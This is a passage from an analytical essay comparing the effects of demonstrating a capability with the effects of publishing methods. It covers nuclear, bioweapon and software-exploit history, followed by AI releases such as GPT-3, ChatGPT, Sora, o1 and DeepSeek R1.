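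But shortages depend partly on how badly a government wants something. Groves told Congress in October 1945 that another country would need 5 to 20 years to build a bomb. He was right about the obstacles, but he didn't expect Stalin to sacrifice the needs of an impoverished population, seize factories from Eastern Europe and send huge numbers of people to look for uranium. A demonstration that supplies no materials can still lead to a bomb sooner if it persuades a government to take such measures.

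Spying also saved time. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to work fast. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that spies saved Soviet scientists about two years. There is no comparable estimate of how much time the bombing of Hiroshima saved. If the Soviet project had stayed at its early 1945 size, it would probably have needed far more than two extra years, in which case the bombing sped up the Soviet bomb more than the stolen details did. However, Holloway believes Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even without Hiroshima, and Stalin might have expanded the project when the war ended.

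### What the Americans published

Smyth's report outlined the method, which puts it on the third rung of the disclosure ladder. Groves allowed it to reveal which ways of producing bomb material had worked and roughly how, because he thought people would learn this from the newspapers. He kept back engineering details. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein writes that some critics thought the general picture needed protecting more than the details, because it could serve as a road map and anyone who followed it would discover the details along the way.

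The first American edition of the report mentioned that an unexpected problem had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors from working. The next edition omitted that sentence, but the Soviet government's Russian translation included it. An American physicist who compared the editions in 1948 concluded that Soviet readers had noticed the deletion, and Wellerstein treats this as an example of how hiding something draws attention to it. A reader of the blog later found the sentence in the British edition too, so the translators may have taken it from there.

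Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, describes how nine University of Pennsylvania scientists who had never worked on the bomb held seminars on it in autumn 1945, using Smyth's report and prewar physics papers. Their draft book included the basic idea behind the Nagasaki bomb, implosion, which the government kept secret until 1951. One naval officer suspected that former bomb scientists had given them hints. Even if they worked out implosion without help, they had only an idea on paper and no way of making plutonium.

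Groves's staff then had trouble censoring the book, because telling the group exactly what to remove would confirm that those parts were right. An AI company could face the same problem if it asked outside researchers not to publish a particular method.

Smyth cited the hydrogen bomb as further evidence that official publications mattered little, since the United States released nothing about how it worked and the Soviet Union still built one quickly. But an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that American hydrogen bomb tests encouraged other countries and gave them essential technical information through the fallout. Similarly, people who try a company's product may learn more about how it is built than the company meant to reveal.

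### The al-Qaeda memo

The best-known evidence for the misuse claim is a message about biological and chemical weapons that Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, wrote to the group's military chief in April 1999. It was on a computer that a *Wall Street Journal* reporter bought in Kabul after the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces part of the message, in which al-Zawahiri wrote, "We only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He was referring to public warnings that people could make such weapons from materials that were easy to get.

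In November 1997, the US defense secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. His warning was close to a pure attention hazard, because he gave no instructions and specialists already knew about the danger.

Al-Zawahiri's explanation may not be entirely accurate. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, thought al-Qaeda became interested after a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. Harmouch (2026) describes al-Qaeda's work on weapons of mass destruction as the result of a longstanding ambition, and Osama bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. The warnings may therefore have affected which weapons the group considered more than whether it wanted any.

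Officials' warnings about biological weapons didn't give al-Qaeda the ability to build one. Its programme started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The first scientist failed to obtain what he needed and complained about money, and al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His replacement had only a bachelor's degree, and the group abandoned its laboratory after the American invasion. Aum Shinrikyo was much richer, but its attempt to use anthrax also failed. Officials had exaggerated how easy these weapons were to make, so their warnings may have led al-Qaeda to waste some effort. A similar warning could be more dangerous if it reached a group with better scientists.

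### Bird flu and horsepox

Biologists have argued about whether withholding methods still helps once a result is known. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, an expert board advising the US government recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Fouchier had already described his result at a conference, so the board could at most keep the methods secret.

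Supporters of this plan thought fewer people could repeat the work if they had to rediscover the methods. Opponents replied that a competent flu laboratory could guess much of the approach once it knew the result, and that people monitoring outbreaks needed the details. Nobody found a practical way to give the methods only to people with a good reason to have them. In March 2012 the board considered revised papers and changed its mind, unanimously about Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 about Fouchier's. Both journals then published the papers in full.

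The reversal doesn't settle whether the methods mattered, because the board had also received clearer information about how dangerous the viruses were and how the research might help public health. But the dispute is a good example of feasibility being in doubt, since some scientists had questioned whether H5N1 could ever spread this way in mammals.

In 2017 it became widely known that a Canadian team led by David Evans had made horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from synthetic DNA. The journal *PLOS ONE* published the work in January 2018. Critics objected to both the demonstration and the published methods, because the work suggested that someone could recreate smallpox. Evans answered that this had been foreseeable since another team made poliovirus in 2002, and that governments needed to accept it and prepare. He may have been right that specialists learned little about what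 was possible, but that doesn't show how much less expert people learned from the news, or how much time the methods would save someone who already wanted to try.

### Announcing a software flaw and publishing the code

The stages of disclosure are more distinct in software security. A researcher can announce that a flaw exists, describe it, or publish an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to attack a system. Companies also record attacks on millions of computers.

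Experts sometimes need little more than an announcement to work out the details. In July 2008 Dan Kaminsky announced that he had found a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Software companies released fixes the same day, but he planned to keep the details secret for about a month and asked other researchers not to speculate publicly. Thirteen days later one of them posted a guess that was largely correct, and a security company accidentally published a fuller explanation. Exploit code followed within days. The fixes had given some clues, so experts had slightly more than the announcement to work from.

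Less expert attackers may wait for the code. In May 2019 Microsoft warned about BlueKeep, a flaw in older versions of Windows that could let malicious software spread between computers without users clicking anything. Several security companies built exploits and kept them private. In September a widely used security-testing tool added a public exploit, and in early November researchers saw the first broad campaign of attacks, which used that code to install cryptocurrency-mining software. Attackers had known about a valuable target for almost four months before the code came out, but the warning alone didn't produce visible mass attacks, though a few skilled groups could have used the flaw earlier without anyone noticing.

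In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş measured attacks on software flaws before and after the flaws were publicly disclosed. Using data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software, they checked when files that Symantec later identified as exploits had first appeared. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

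That increase is too large to dismiss, but we can't tell how much of it came from the announcement itself. Public disclosure often includes a description of the flaw and a fix, and other people may soon publish exploits. Attackers can also compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the fix changed. Bilge and Dumitraş studied flaws that someone was already exploiting, so their results are better evidence of how a known attack spreads than of whether an announcement inspires the first attempt.

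Most announcements of software flaws don't lead to known attacks. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, in *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (2020), found evidence of attacks on only about one in twenty of the flaws published between 2009 and 2018. Thousands of new flaws appear every year, so attackers can't attend to them all. A famous AI company's announcement of a single new ability will get far more attention, so this figure is an imperfect guide to AI.

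### How far the comparisons apply to AI

The nuclear case has most in common with competition between large AI laboratories. By 1939, physicists in several countries were following the same line of research, much as AI laboratories often work on similar ideas, and success required enormous investment. But an AI laboratory can buy or rent computing power from companies that want to sell it, whereas Groves was trying to keep uranium away from the Soviet Union. A demonstration that persuades investors may therefore bring in usable resources more quickly than Hiroshima did. But it may change less if, as Christiano argues, the leading laboratories learn little from published results.

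Al-Qaeda's failure is reassuring about misuse only while people need materials and specialists they can't get. An AI system can't supply a pathogen, but it might supply some of the expertise, and many forms of fraud or hacking need no rare materials. If such a system is available to the public, a person who sees a demonstration can try to repeat it the same day.

Releasing a model's weights is more like publishing an exploit than publishing Smyth's report. Smyth's readers still needed reactors, but someone who downloads a model has the working system and needs only a computer able to run it. Releasing weights may differ from publishing the report even more than publishing an exploit does, because a downloaded model can help its user look for another way into a computer that has been patched against a particular exploit.

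## The GPT-3 case: publicity and technical details compared

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper about GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest version of its predecessor, GPT-2. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write plausible news stories from a short description of the task and perhaps a few examples. The paper described how OpenAI had built the model, but the company did not release the training code or the weights. In June it began letting early customers use GPT-3 through its own servers.

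Two years later, Ben Cottier tried to estimate how much different kinds of disclosure had helped other developers. His study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, covers the effects of training code, data, settings and simply knowing about GPT-3. He did most of the research between April and August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, when a few million dollars of computing was enough to match GPT-3.

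### How Cottier made the estimates

Cottier spent about 500 hours on case studies of nine models, GPT-3 and eight others of a similar design. He built a database of each model's completion date, cost and team size, and of what its developers published. He also interviewed or wrote to about 30 people, roughly 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

Where he lacked facts, he used his own judgement and gave a 90% interval, a range that he thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. These intervals describe how unsure he was, rather than the margin of error from a sample.

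| What Cottier estimated | For whom | Best guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much earlier GPT-3 came than expected | The whole field | 11 months | 5–17 months |
| Speed-up from knowing about GPT-3 | Google and DeepMind | 6 months | 1–18 months |
| Time that published training code would have saved | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1–6 months |
| Time that published training code would have saved | Meta | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
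| Delay from lack of ready-made training data | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |
| Time that GPT-3's published settings saved | EleutherAI | 2 weeks | 0–6 weeks |
| Computing that published settings saved | Anyone copying GPT-3 | 8%, about $440,000 | 1–20%, $68,000–$1.6 million |

Hyperparameters are training settings, such as how much a model changes at each step. Bad settings can ruin an expensive run, so developers usually test their choices on smaller models first. OpenAI published GPT-3's settings, and EleutherAI based its own on them.

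Cottier derived the 8% from two estimates of how much of a project's computing goes to finding good settings. His own first guess was 35%, and a researcher at an AI company told him about 10%. He gave the researcher's figure three times the weight of his own, which came to 16%, then halved that because a group copying GPT-3 could have started from settings published for other models. He puts the time EleutherAI saved at two weeks in his detailed account but one month in his summary.

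Cottier also ranked what made it easier or more likely for others to build similar models. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities came first, followed by sponsors who gave away computing power, and then free software for training large models. The main obstacle was a lack of computing power, followed by a lack of expertise. He estimated that computing made up 87% of a typical project's combined spending on computing and salaries.

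### A rich rival and a group of volunteers

Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers to build something like GPT-3. According to Rethink Priorities, they didn't appreciate how useful such a model would be or how predictably models would improve with size. That makes them a real example of the rich laboratory that waits because it doubts a project will work.

Technical details would have helped other developers much less than publicity. Copying GPT-3 cost Meta about $6 million in computing, including experiments and failed attempts, so the published settings lowered the cost by well under a tenth. That saving would change a laboratory's decision only if it was already very close to starting. Cottier was also 90% confident that training code published a year or more after a model speeds up the leading developers by no more than a month, because they have their own code.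 He thought new code could matter more if it contained efficiency improvements they hadn't found.

By contrast, EleutherAI, a group of mostly part-time volunteers, had already decided to copy GPT-3. It started writing the code for its main attempt in December 2020 and released GPT-NeoX-20B, which has about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3, in February 2022. Cottier's estimates suggest that ready-made code and data would have saved the group around three of those fourteen months, or less if it was working on the code and data at the same time.

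Even with more technical details about GPT-3, EleutherAI would still have been short of chips. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research, including Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's leading members. Google had lent the group computers through a free scheme for researchers, but it couldn't lend enough for a model the size of GPT-3, and by December 2020 the group was ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company that was moving into cloud computing, offered its hardware in return for help testing it. In April 2021 Leahy said the bottleneck was "literally hardware", because a worldwide chip shortage was delaying CoreWeave's orders.

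More chips might not have been enough either. Sid Black, who led much of the work, thought there was a 40–50% chance that the group had the skill to copy GPT-3 and lacked only the computing power. Cottier suspected this was too high, because the group never encountered the problems that would arise at full size, but he put the chance above 20%.

The finished model would have helped a group like this most. Cottier calculated that running BLOOM, an open-weights model of about GPT-3's size, for a day cost around $240 in rented computing and produced 150 million words. He thought one very good computer science graduate could get it working within three months.

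Publicity may still have helped the volunteers indirectly, by attracting sponsors who provided some of the hardware they couldn't afford. A student who copied GPT-2 on free Google computers told Shevlane that the model had been good marketing for Google's chips. CoreWeave wanted to learn what customers would need for training large language models, and it would have had less reason to care if few people had heard of GPT-3.

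Which half of the table matters more depends on what someone is worried about. Cottier cared most about who builds very powerful AI and when, so he considered the effects on the leading developers more important. Someone worried about models that no company controls would pay more attention to EleutherAI and Meta, for which computing power, skill and code were the deciding factors.

### How firm the six months are

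The estimate for Google and DeepMind is the best number available in the study for the race claim, and it has a weak foundation. Cottier began by asking when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3, and averaged three answers:

- Extending the average trends in the computing used to train AI systems gave a date 25 months after the real one. He gave this 30% of the weight, because a trend through typical systems probably predicts the most expensive ones too late.
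- Assuming that the largest systems use about ten times as much computing as the trend gave 2 months, which got 50%.
- A researcher at an AI safety laboratory thought GPT-3 had probably pushed others towards large models about a year early. That got 20%.

The weighted average is 11 months, but the answers vary widely, and only the researcher's falls inside the interval of 5 to 17 months. Cottier acknowledged that the interval should probably be wider because his estimates weren't independent of each other.

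He then started from the 11 months to estimate how much GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind, and lowered the figure to six. One reason was that Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, didn't think GPT-3 had surprised specialists, though she called it "impressive from an engineering point of view". Another was that the leading laboratories had become more interested in language models since about 2018, which the trends didn't fully capture. He widened the interval to 1–18 months because he knew almost nothing about what the two companies had been planning. He also counted the researcher's remark about a year as evidence at this stage, so it influenced the result twice.

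It is doubtful that DeepMind needed GPT-3 to prompt it to build larger language models. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author on DeepMind's Gopher paper, told Cottier that colleagues had started building them soon after he arrived in October 2019, more than six months before the GPT-3 paper. He said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". This is consistent with GPT-3 speeding up the work, but it sounds more like a laboratory moving extra staff to a project already under way than one that was waiting to start.

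Irving also didn't specify whether the push came from knowledge of GPT-3 before publication, the paper or the later publicity, and Cottier couldn't separate them. The six-month figure therefore compares what happened with a world in which OpenAI published none of the relevant research, not with one in which it showed what GPT-3 could do but kept the method secret. All nine developers published their model's design and settings, so the case studies contain no example of a demonstration without those details.

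Ranking publicity above everything else has a similar problem. Cottier admitted that the effects of hype are hard to measure, and that he was very uncertain whether it had strongly influenced any particular leading developer. He also judged that published details of how to build these models significantly affected their spread, more than published code or data did.

The estimates also concern different audiences. Those for knowledge are about Google and DeepMind, and those for code are about EleutherAI and Meta. The intervals overlap too. If knowing about GPT-3 saved Google two months and the code would have saved EleutherAI five, both would be within Cottier's ranges. The estimates of six months and two months therefore don't give a measured ratio, but his argument that the richest laboratories were held back more by a lack of conviction than by a lack of code doesn't depend on the exact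 numbers.

### Seven weeks between the paper and the publicity

OpenAI had tried to limit publicity for GPT-3. One of its staff told Shevlane that the company delayed the paper, partly out of concern about speeding up progress towards human-level AI, and then released "just a really big, dull paper" full of graphs and analysis. OpenAI didn't publish its usual blog post, and it gave little prominence to samples of GPT-3's writing. Cottier guessed that the delay was about four months. The staff member thought a few months didn't really count, and said it was stressful to wait when another laboratory might publish first.

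The plan worked for about seven weeks. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak until 11 July, then rose sharply to that peak in the week of 19–25 July. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets from the same period and found a similar jump. The most popular tweets came from early users showing GPT-3 writing working software.

OpenAI's customers therefore made the most effective demonstrations, which they could do only because they had access to the model. A company that wants to sell access can hardly stop people from showing what its model does. The publicity is also hard to attribute to demonstration alone, because viewers saw that outsiders could use the model for their own purposes.

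The gap between the paper in May and the publicity in July doesn't help much in separating their effects. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020. Meta later took 78 days to get from the start of its project to a trained copy of GPT-3, so a team reacting to either the paper or the publicity would have had time to train a model by then. Specialists also read papers that the public ignores, so flat Google search traffic is weak evidence of what people at DeepMind were discussing in June.

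### Why GPT-2 was easier to copy

GPT-2 had attracted attention partly because OpenAI at first withheld the largest version. Leahy, then an undergraduate in Germany, told Shevlane that withholding it had given the model a mystique. He expected OpenAI's warnings to put off established researchers, but they made copying GPT-2 more attractive to him. This is an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

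OpenAI had published code that Leahy called "basically 80% of what you need", and Google gave him computing worth about $43,000. After about 200 hours of work he had a model, but it turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's, and he decided not to release it. In August 2019, six months after OpenAI's announcement, two graduate students at Brown University published a copy of OpenAI's model that performed almost as well.

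GPT-3 became far more famous than GPT-2, yet the first successful copy, Meta's OPT-175B, didn't appear for two years. Even then, researchers had to apply for the weights. Shevlane attributes the slower copying mainly to scale. GPT-2 generally fitted on a single chip, while GPT-3 had to run across many machines, which required money and specialist engineering. More publicity didn't speed up copying among people without those resources.

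### Diffusion cascades

Technical details can matter more together than Cottier's low figures for individual details suggest. He described a "diffusion cascade", in which other groups publish tools, data, smaller models and methods until outsiders have most of what they need to rebuild a model its developer kept closed. On a scale of importance from 1 to 5, he gave free software tools a 5, the accumulation of published methods a 4, and smaller models and datasets a 3 each.

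In 2019 the chip company Nvidia published Megatron-LM, a program for training large language models. OpenAI never released the equivalent software for GPT-3, and Nvidia's researchers spent time developing a substitute. Meta, EleutherAI, the Israeli company AI21 Labs and the group behind BLOOM later used Megatron-LM. Meta also trained OPT-175B partly on a large collection of text that EleutherAI had assembled.

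Each estimate in the table is for one disclosure in a field where people already shared a great deal. Published settings saved only 8% because a copier could have used someone else's. If every developer had withheld settings, tools and data, the combined delay would probably have been much longer than the separate estimates suggest. The comparison with publicity is therefore most useful to a single company deciding whether to publish one more thing, and is a poor guide to what would happen if the whole field became secretive.

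### Whether the paper was a demonstration

Shevlane found that some researchers concerned about AI risk considered the GPT-3 paper more dangerous than the model. They worried that the paper had shown everyone that a very large model gains impressive abilities when it has enough data and computing power. Leahy told Shevlane that researchers had widely dismissed such scaling as silly before GPT-3, and that changing their minds was "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever".

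Yet Leahy was trying to build an open copy of GPT-3 at the time, so that researchers with little money could study it and prepare for riskier models. This came close to putting the slogan into practice. His position is consistent if the paper had already caused most of the harm, though people who want to release a model also have a motive to believe that it had.

The GPT-3 paper demonstrated how well the model performed, which is the second rung of the disclosure ladder, and gave technical details of its design and settings, which go beyond the third. It probably served Google and DeepMind mainly as a demonstration, because they could already have built such a model. EleutherAI used the technical details, copying the settings.

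GPT-3's results, though, revealed much of the method. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the model's design and training were very similar to GPT-2's, and that computing power was the scarcest ingredient. In January 2020 OpenAI had also published research on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with more parameters, data and computing. A well-equipped rival that saw GPT-3 succeed and knew its size could guess most of the method, which was to build a much bigger model of the same kind.

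GPT-3 is therefore an unusually favourable case for the slogan. The same employee contrasted it with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which depended more on "algorithmic secret sauce". A rival who saw AlphaFold succeed would learn that the problem was solvable, but would still have to find the ideas that solved it.

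## Later AI releases compared: ChatGPT, image and video generators, reasoning models

OpenAI published GPT-3's results and much of its method in a single paper, so nobody can tell which of them influenced its rivals. Some later releases make the two easier to separate. ChatGPT gave the public a new way to use a kind of model that developers could already pay to use. OpenAI showed pictures from DALL-E and videos from Sora many months before most people could make their own. It offered access to its reasoning model o1 from the first day but hid most of the model's reasoning from users.

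### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, developers had gained access to one of the GPT-3.5 models on 15 March, more than eight months earlier. OpenAI had also described the main training method, which uses human ratings to teach a model to follow instructions. The November release added a version trained for conversation and a free website. Carpenter (2022) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* that ChatGPT had more than a million users within six days.

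ChatGPT's release therefore gave rivals hardly any new technical information, but it greatly changed the audience and the presentation. That makes it a good test of whether publicity and easy access can set off a race, though it can't separate the effects of the two.

Google's management declared a "code red" within about three weeks of ChatGPT's release. SiliconANGLE (2022), citing the *New York Times*, reported that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had rearranged the company's meetings around the threat. 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT as teams reassigned* reported that managers moved staff from several departments to build and release AI products. Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* reported that they also asked the two founders for help. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March 2023, sixteen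 weeks after ChatGPT.

Of the cases here, this one has the best evidence that a rival was reacting, because the reports tie particular decisions to ChatGPT. But Google had already shown a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, and Bard ran on a version of it. In terms of the start-or-wait model, Google had little doubt that a chatbot would work, but ChatGPT gave it more to lose by waiting, since people might ask ChatGPT questions they would otherwise have typed into Google. The sixteen weeks measure how fast Google could turn an existing model into a product.

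On the safety part of the race claim, *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says ChatGPT's release appeared to spur "frantic corner-cutting" by competitors. Its main example is Google's "green lane", a fast track through the company's safety and ethics reviews. The report compares the result to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. By contrast, it praises Anthropic for holding back its chatbot Claude.

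Helen Toner, one of the paper's authors, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she knew more about the company than most outside critics. But outsiders know about Google's green lane only from press reports, and a faster review may be worse or may just involve less paperwork. The example shows that Google relaxed a procedure under pressure, but not whether Bard was more dangerous as a result. The pressure also came from a product with a million users rather than from a demo.

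Three years later the roles were reversed. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and in early December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent staff a "code red" memo. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman also used the memo to promise a new reasoning model for the following week, one that had already beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3, so OpenAI must have done most of the work on it before Google's release. A competitor's success can make a company launch a model sooner without much changing when the company was able to build it.

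### What investors learned from ChatGPT

Investors also reacted, though some figures overstate their reaction. Carta, which manages share records for startups, found that AI companies on its platform raised $754 million in Series A rounds (usually a startup's first large funding round) in the first quarter of 2023. That was 58% more than in the previous quarter, and AI's share of all Series A money rose from 10% to 27%. But funding for other startups fell by 54% that quarter. If it had stayed level, AI's share would have risen only to about 14%.

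The same caution applies to the whole year. Tech Brew's *AI is gobbling up a bigger slice* (2023) used data from the research company Crunchbase to show that AI's share of American venture capital had more than doubled, to about a quarter, while the market shrank. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, found that venture investors began to invest smaller amounts more often after ChatGPT's release. Small investments suit companies that build on somebody else's model, but they won't pay for training a rival to GPT-4.

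Share prices offer a more precise test, because researchers can measure how they moved in the days after a release. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) used a language model to classify 19,265 work tasks by whether a tool like ChatGPT could at least halve the time they took. They combined these results with data on companies' employees to estimate how exposed each listed American company was. During the two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, the most exposed fifth of companies outperformed the least exposed fifth by more than 0.4 percentage points a day. A later version of the study gives a total of 5% for the two weeks. By the end of March 2023 the gap had passed 9%.

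This suggests that many investors learned something from ChatGPT that they hadn't learned from eight months of developer access to similar models. The effect also appeared when Eisfeldt and colleagues compared companies within the same industry, so a general rise in technology shares that fortnight doesn't fully explain it. But the study covers companies whose employees might work faster with AI, and it doesn't show how much extra money went to laboratories trying to match OpenAI.

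Other studies found weaker or narrower effects. *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) describes one study that found share prices hardly moved when companies mentioned ChatGPT in official filings, and another that found significant gains only for companies with substantial AI investments. Investors also reacted to other releases. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 major model releases and finds that companies whose shares tend to move with AI use outperformed others around the release dates.

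### DALL-E and Sora: shown long before release

In January 2021 OpenAI published pictures that its model DALL-E had made from written descriptions, such as an armchair in the shape of an avocado. Outsiders couldn't use the model, and OpenAI published a paper on the method in February. But on the day of the demonstration, it also released weights for another model, CLIP, which scores how well a caption matches a picture and which outsiders could use to help build a similar system.

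The demonstration inspired copies. In July 2021 a small team led by Boris Dayma released DALL-E Mini, which it described as an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's results with an open model. Its pictures were much cruder than OpenAI's. CLIP was useful sooner. Within weeks, hobbyists were using its scores to steer existing image software towards a written description.

Stable Diffusion, the first open model to make high-quality pictures from a wide range of descriptions, appeared in August 2022, nineteen months after the DALL-E demonstration. It relied on OpenAI's CLIP to interpret the user's words and on a newer image-making method than the original DALL-E's. So the demonstration gave people a goal, but reaching it took CLIP, a published method and a large public collection of captioned images. Keeping DALL-E itself private gained little time in the end. Carpenter dates its wide release to autumn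 2022, when anyone could already download Stable Diffusion.

OpenAI did something similar with video when it showed films made by Sora on 15 February 2024 and let a small number of artists and safety testers try the model. A technical report explained the general approach, which combined two known techniques, but OpenAI deliberately left out the details needed to build it. OpenAI released Sora to the public in December, almost ten months later.

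Several competitors presented or released video models before OpenAI released Sora to the public. The Chinese company Shengshu and Tsinghua University presented Vidu in April, and Google announced Veo in May. In June Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, let users try Kling, sixteen weeks after Sora's first films. Google announced Veo 2 a week after Sora's public release. CSET's newsletter noted Google's claim that people consistently preferred Veo 2's films to Sora's, though Google ran that comparison itself.

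The best statement about motive comes from Zhu Jun, the Vidu team's chief scientist, who said Sora had turned out to use an approach close to the one his team was already following, and that this made them more determined to continue. His group had published a design of that kind in 2022. This resembles what a DeepMind researcher said about GPT-3, in that the demonstration encouraged people who were already working in that direction. Press reports of Kling's launch also described its approach as similar to Sora's, which suggests that Kuaishou had studied Sora but doesn't show when the project began.

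Volunteers were more open about copying Sora. By March 2024, two projects, Open-Sora and Open-Sora Plan, had begun trying to build public versions. Given their names, they probably wouldn't have started when they did without the demonstration. Their early videos were short and much worse than Sora's, so the demonstration prompted them to try long before they had the means to succeed.

Presentation mattered again when OpenAI launched Sora 2 in 2025. CSET judged that the model wasn't a major advance over its competitors, but that its app could spread AI video the way ChatGPT had spread AI text.

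### o1: results without the reasoning

Language models often do better on hard problems if they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to write long chains of thought. The company published results in mathematics, science and programming, and a chart showing that accuracy rose steadily with more training and with more computation when answering. It named the training technique, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, but did not explain in detail how it had used it. OpenAI also published a few examples of the model's full reasoning, but otherwise showed users only a summary, and gave competitive advantage as one reason.

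Hiding o1's full reasoning made it harder for other developers to distill the model, which means training their own models on its output. The reasoning would have been ideal material for this. But the chart was useful to anyone deciding where to invest, because it suggested that rivals could get better results by spending more on this kind of training. GPT-3 had shown something similar about larger models.

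DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November, ten weeks after o1-preview. It released the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1-preview. Alibaba and Google also released reasoning models before the end of 2024.

Most of these companies were well prepared. Fortune (2024), reporting on an annual survey of the field, noted that by October 2024 several companies had equalled GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before o1, and that reasoning was OpenAI's remaining advantage. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points to earlier hints about reasoning, including OpenAI's paper on rewarding individual reasoning steps and its hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher known for game-playing AI. It also says that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computing power while they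 answer.

DeepSeek was already working in the same direction before o1. In February 2024 it published DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model, along with a form of reinforcement learning that needs fewer computing resources and that it later used for R1. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers credited OpenAI's o1 models with being the first to gain from longer chains of thought. They also described approaches that had failed for them, including scoring individual steps and searching through many possible solutions. If OpenAI had published its method, DeepSeek might have avoided those failures.

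Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers later denied doing this deliberately for R1's reasoning. These accounts could all be partly true, but they don't settle whether DeepSeek would have put as much effort into long reasoning so early if OpenAI had kept o1 secret.

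### What R1's openness added

DeepSeek published R1's method and weights but withheld its training data and code. The effects of both disclosures can therefore be compared with those of the partial secrecy about o1.

The method was enough for small replications. Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released TinyZero, which used the same kind of training to teach a small model to solve a number puzzle for less than $30 in computing. Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, started Open-R1 to rebuild the missing data and code. Nobody had publicly replicated o1's training so quickly in the previous four months.

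DeepSeek's experiments suggest that the finished R1 model was even more useful to a small developer than the method used to train it. Its researchers tried two ways of improving an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. After large-scale reinforcement learning, the model solved 47% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. Training it on examples produced with R1 instead raised the score to 72.6% and took far less computing power.

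This kind of copying didn't require open weights. A team led by Stanford researchers trained a reasoning model called s1 on just 1,000 examples, using reasoning obtained from one of Google's closed models. The team could do this because Google's service displayed the model's reasoning. Whether a developer shows or hides a model's chain of thought can therefore matter more than whether the model is open or closed.

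DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January caused little immediate alarm among investors, but the chip company Nvidia lost 17% of its value on 27 January, after DeepSeek's app had become popular in the United States. As with GPT-3, wide publicity came after the technical information.

### How far behind followers usually are

Open models often follow closed ones by about four months, as R1 followed o1-preview. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had estimated an average of three months since the beginning of 2023.

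Epoch combines many tests into a single index. For each day, its researchers take the best open model and find the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. This is a generous definition of catching up. If they require the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap grows from four months to six. They also warn that open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions and that companies don't always release their best models, so the true gap may be larger.

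Other measures give other answers:

- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for computer security and about seven for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.
- A separate Epoch study, which TIME reported in November 2024, put open models about a year behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.
- The open model GLM-5.2 took six months to overtake GPT-5.2 in Cloutier and colleagues' tests. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) has it matching the newer GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months.

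Falling training costs explain part of this pattern, independently of any demonstration. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) use the term "access effect" for the way better chips and training methods let more developers afford a given level of performance. Training GPT-3 on rented computers cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that.

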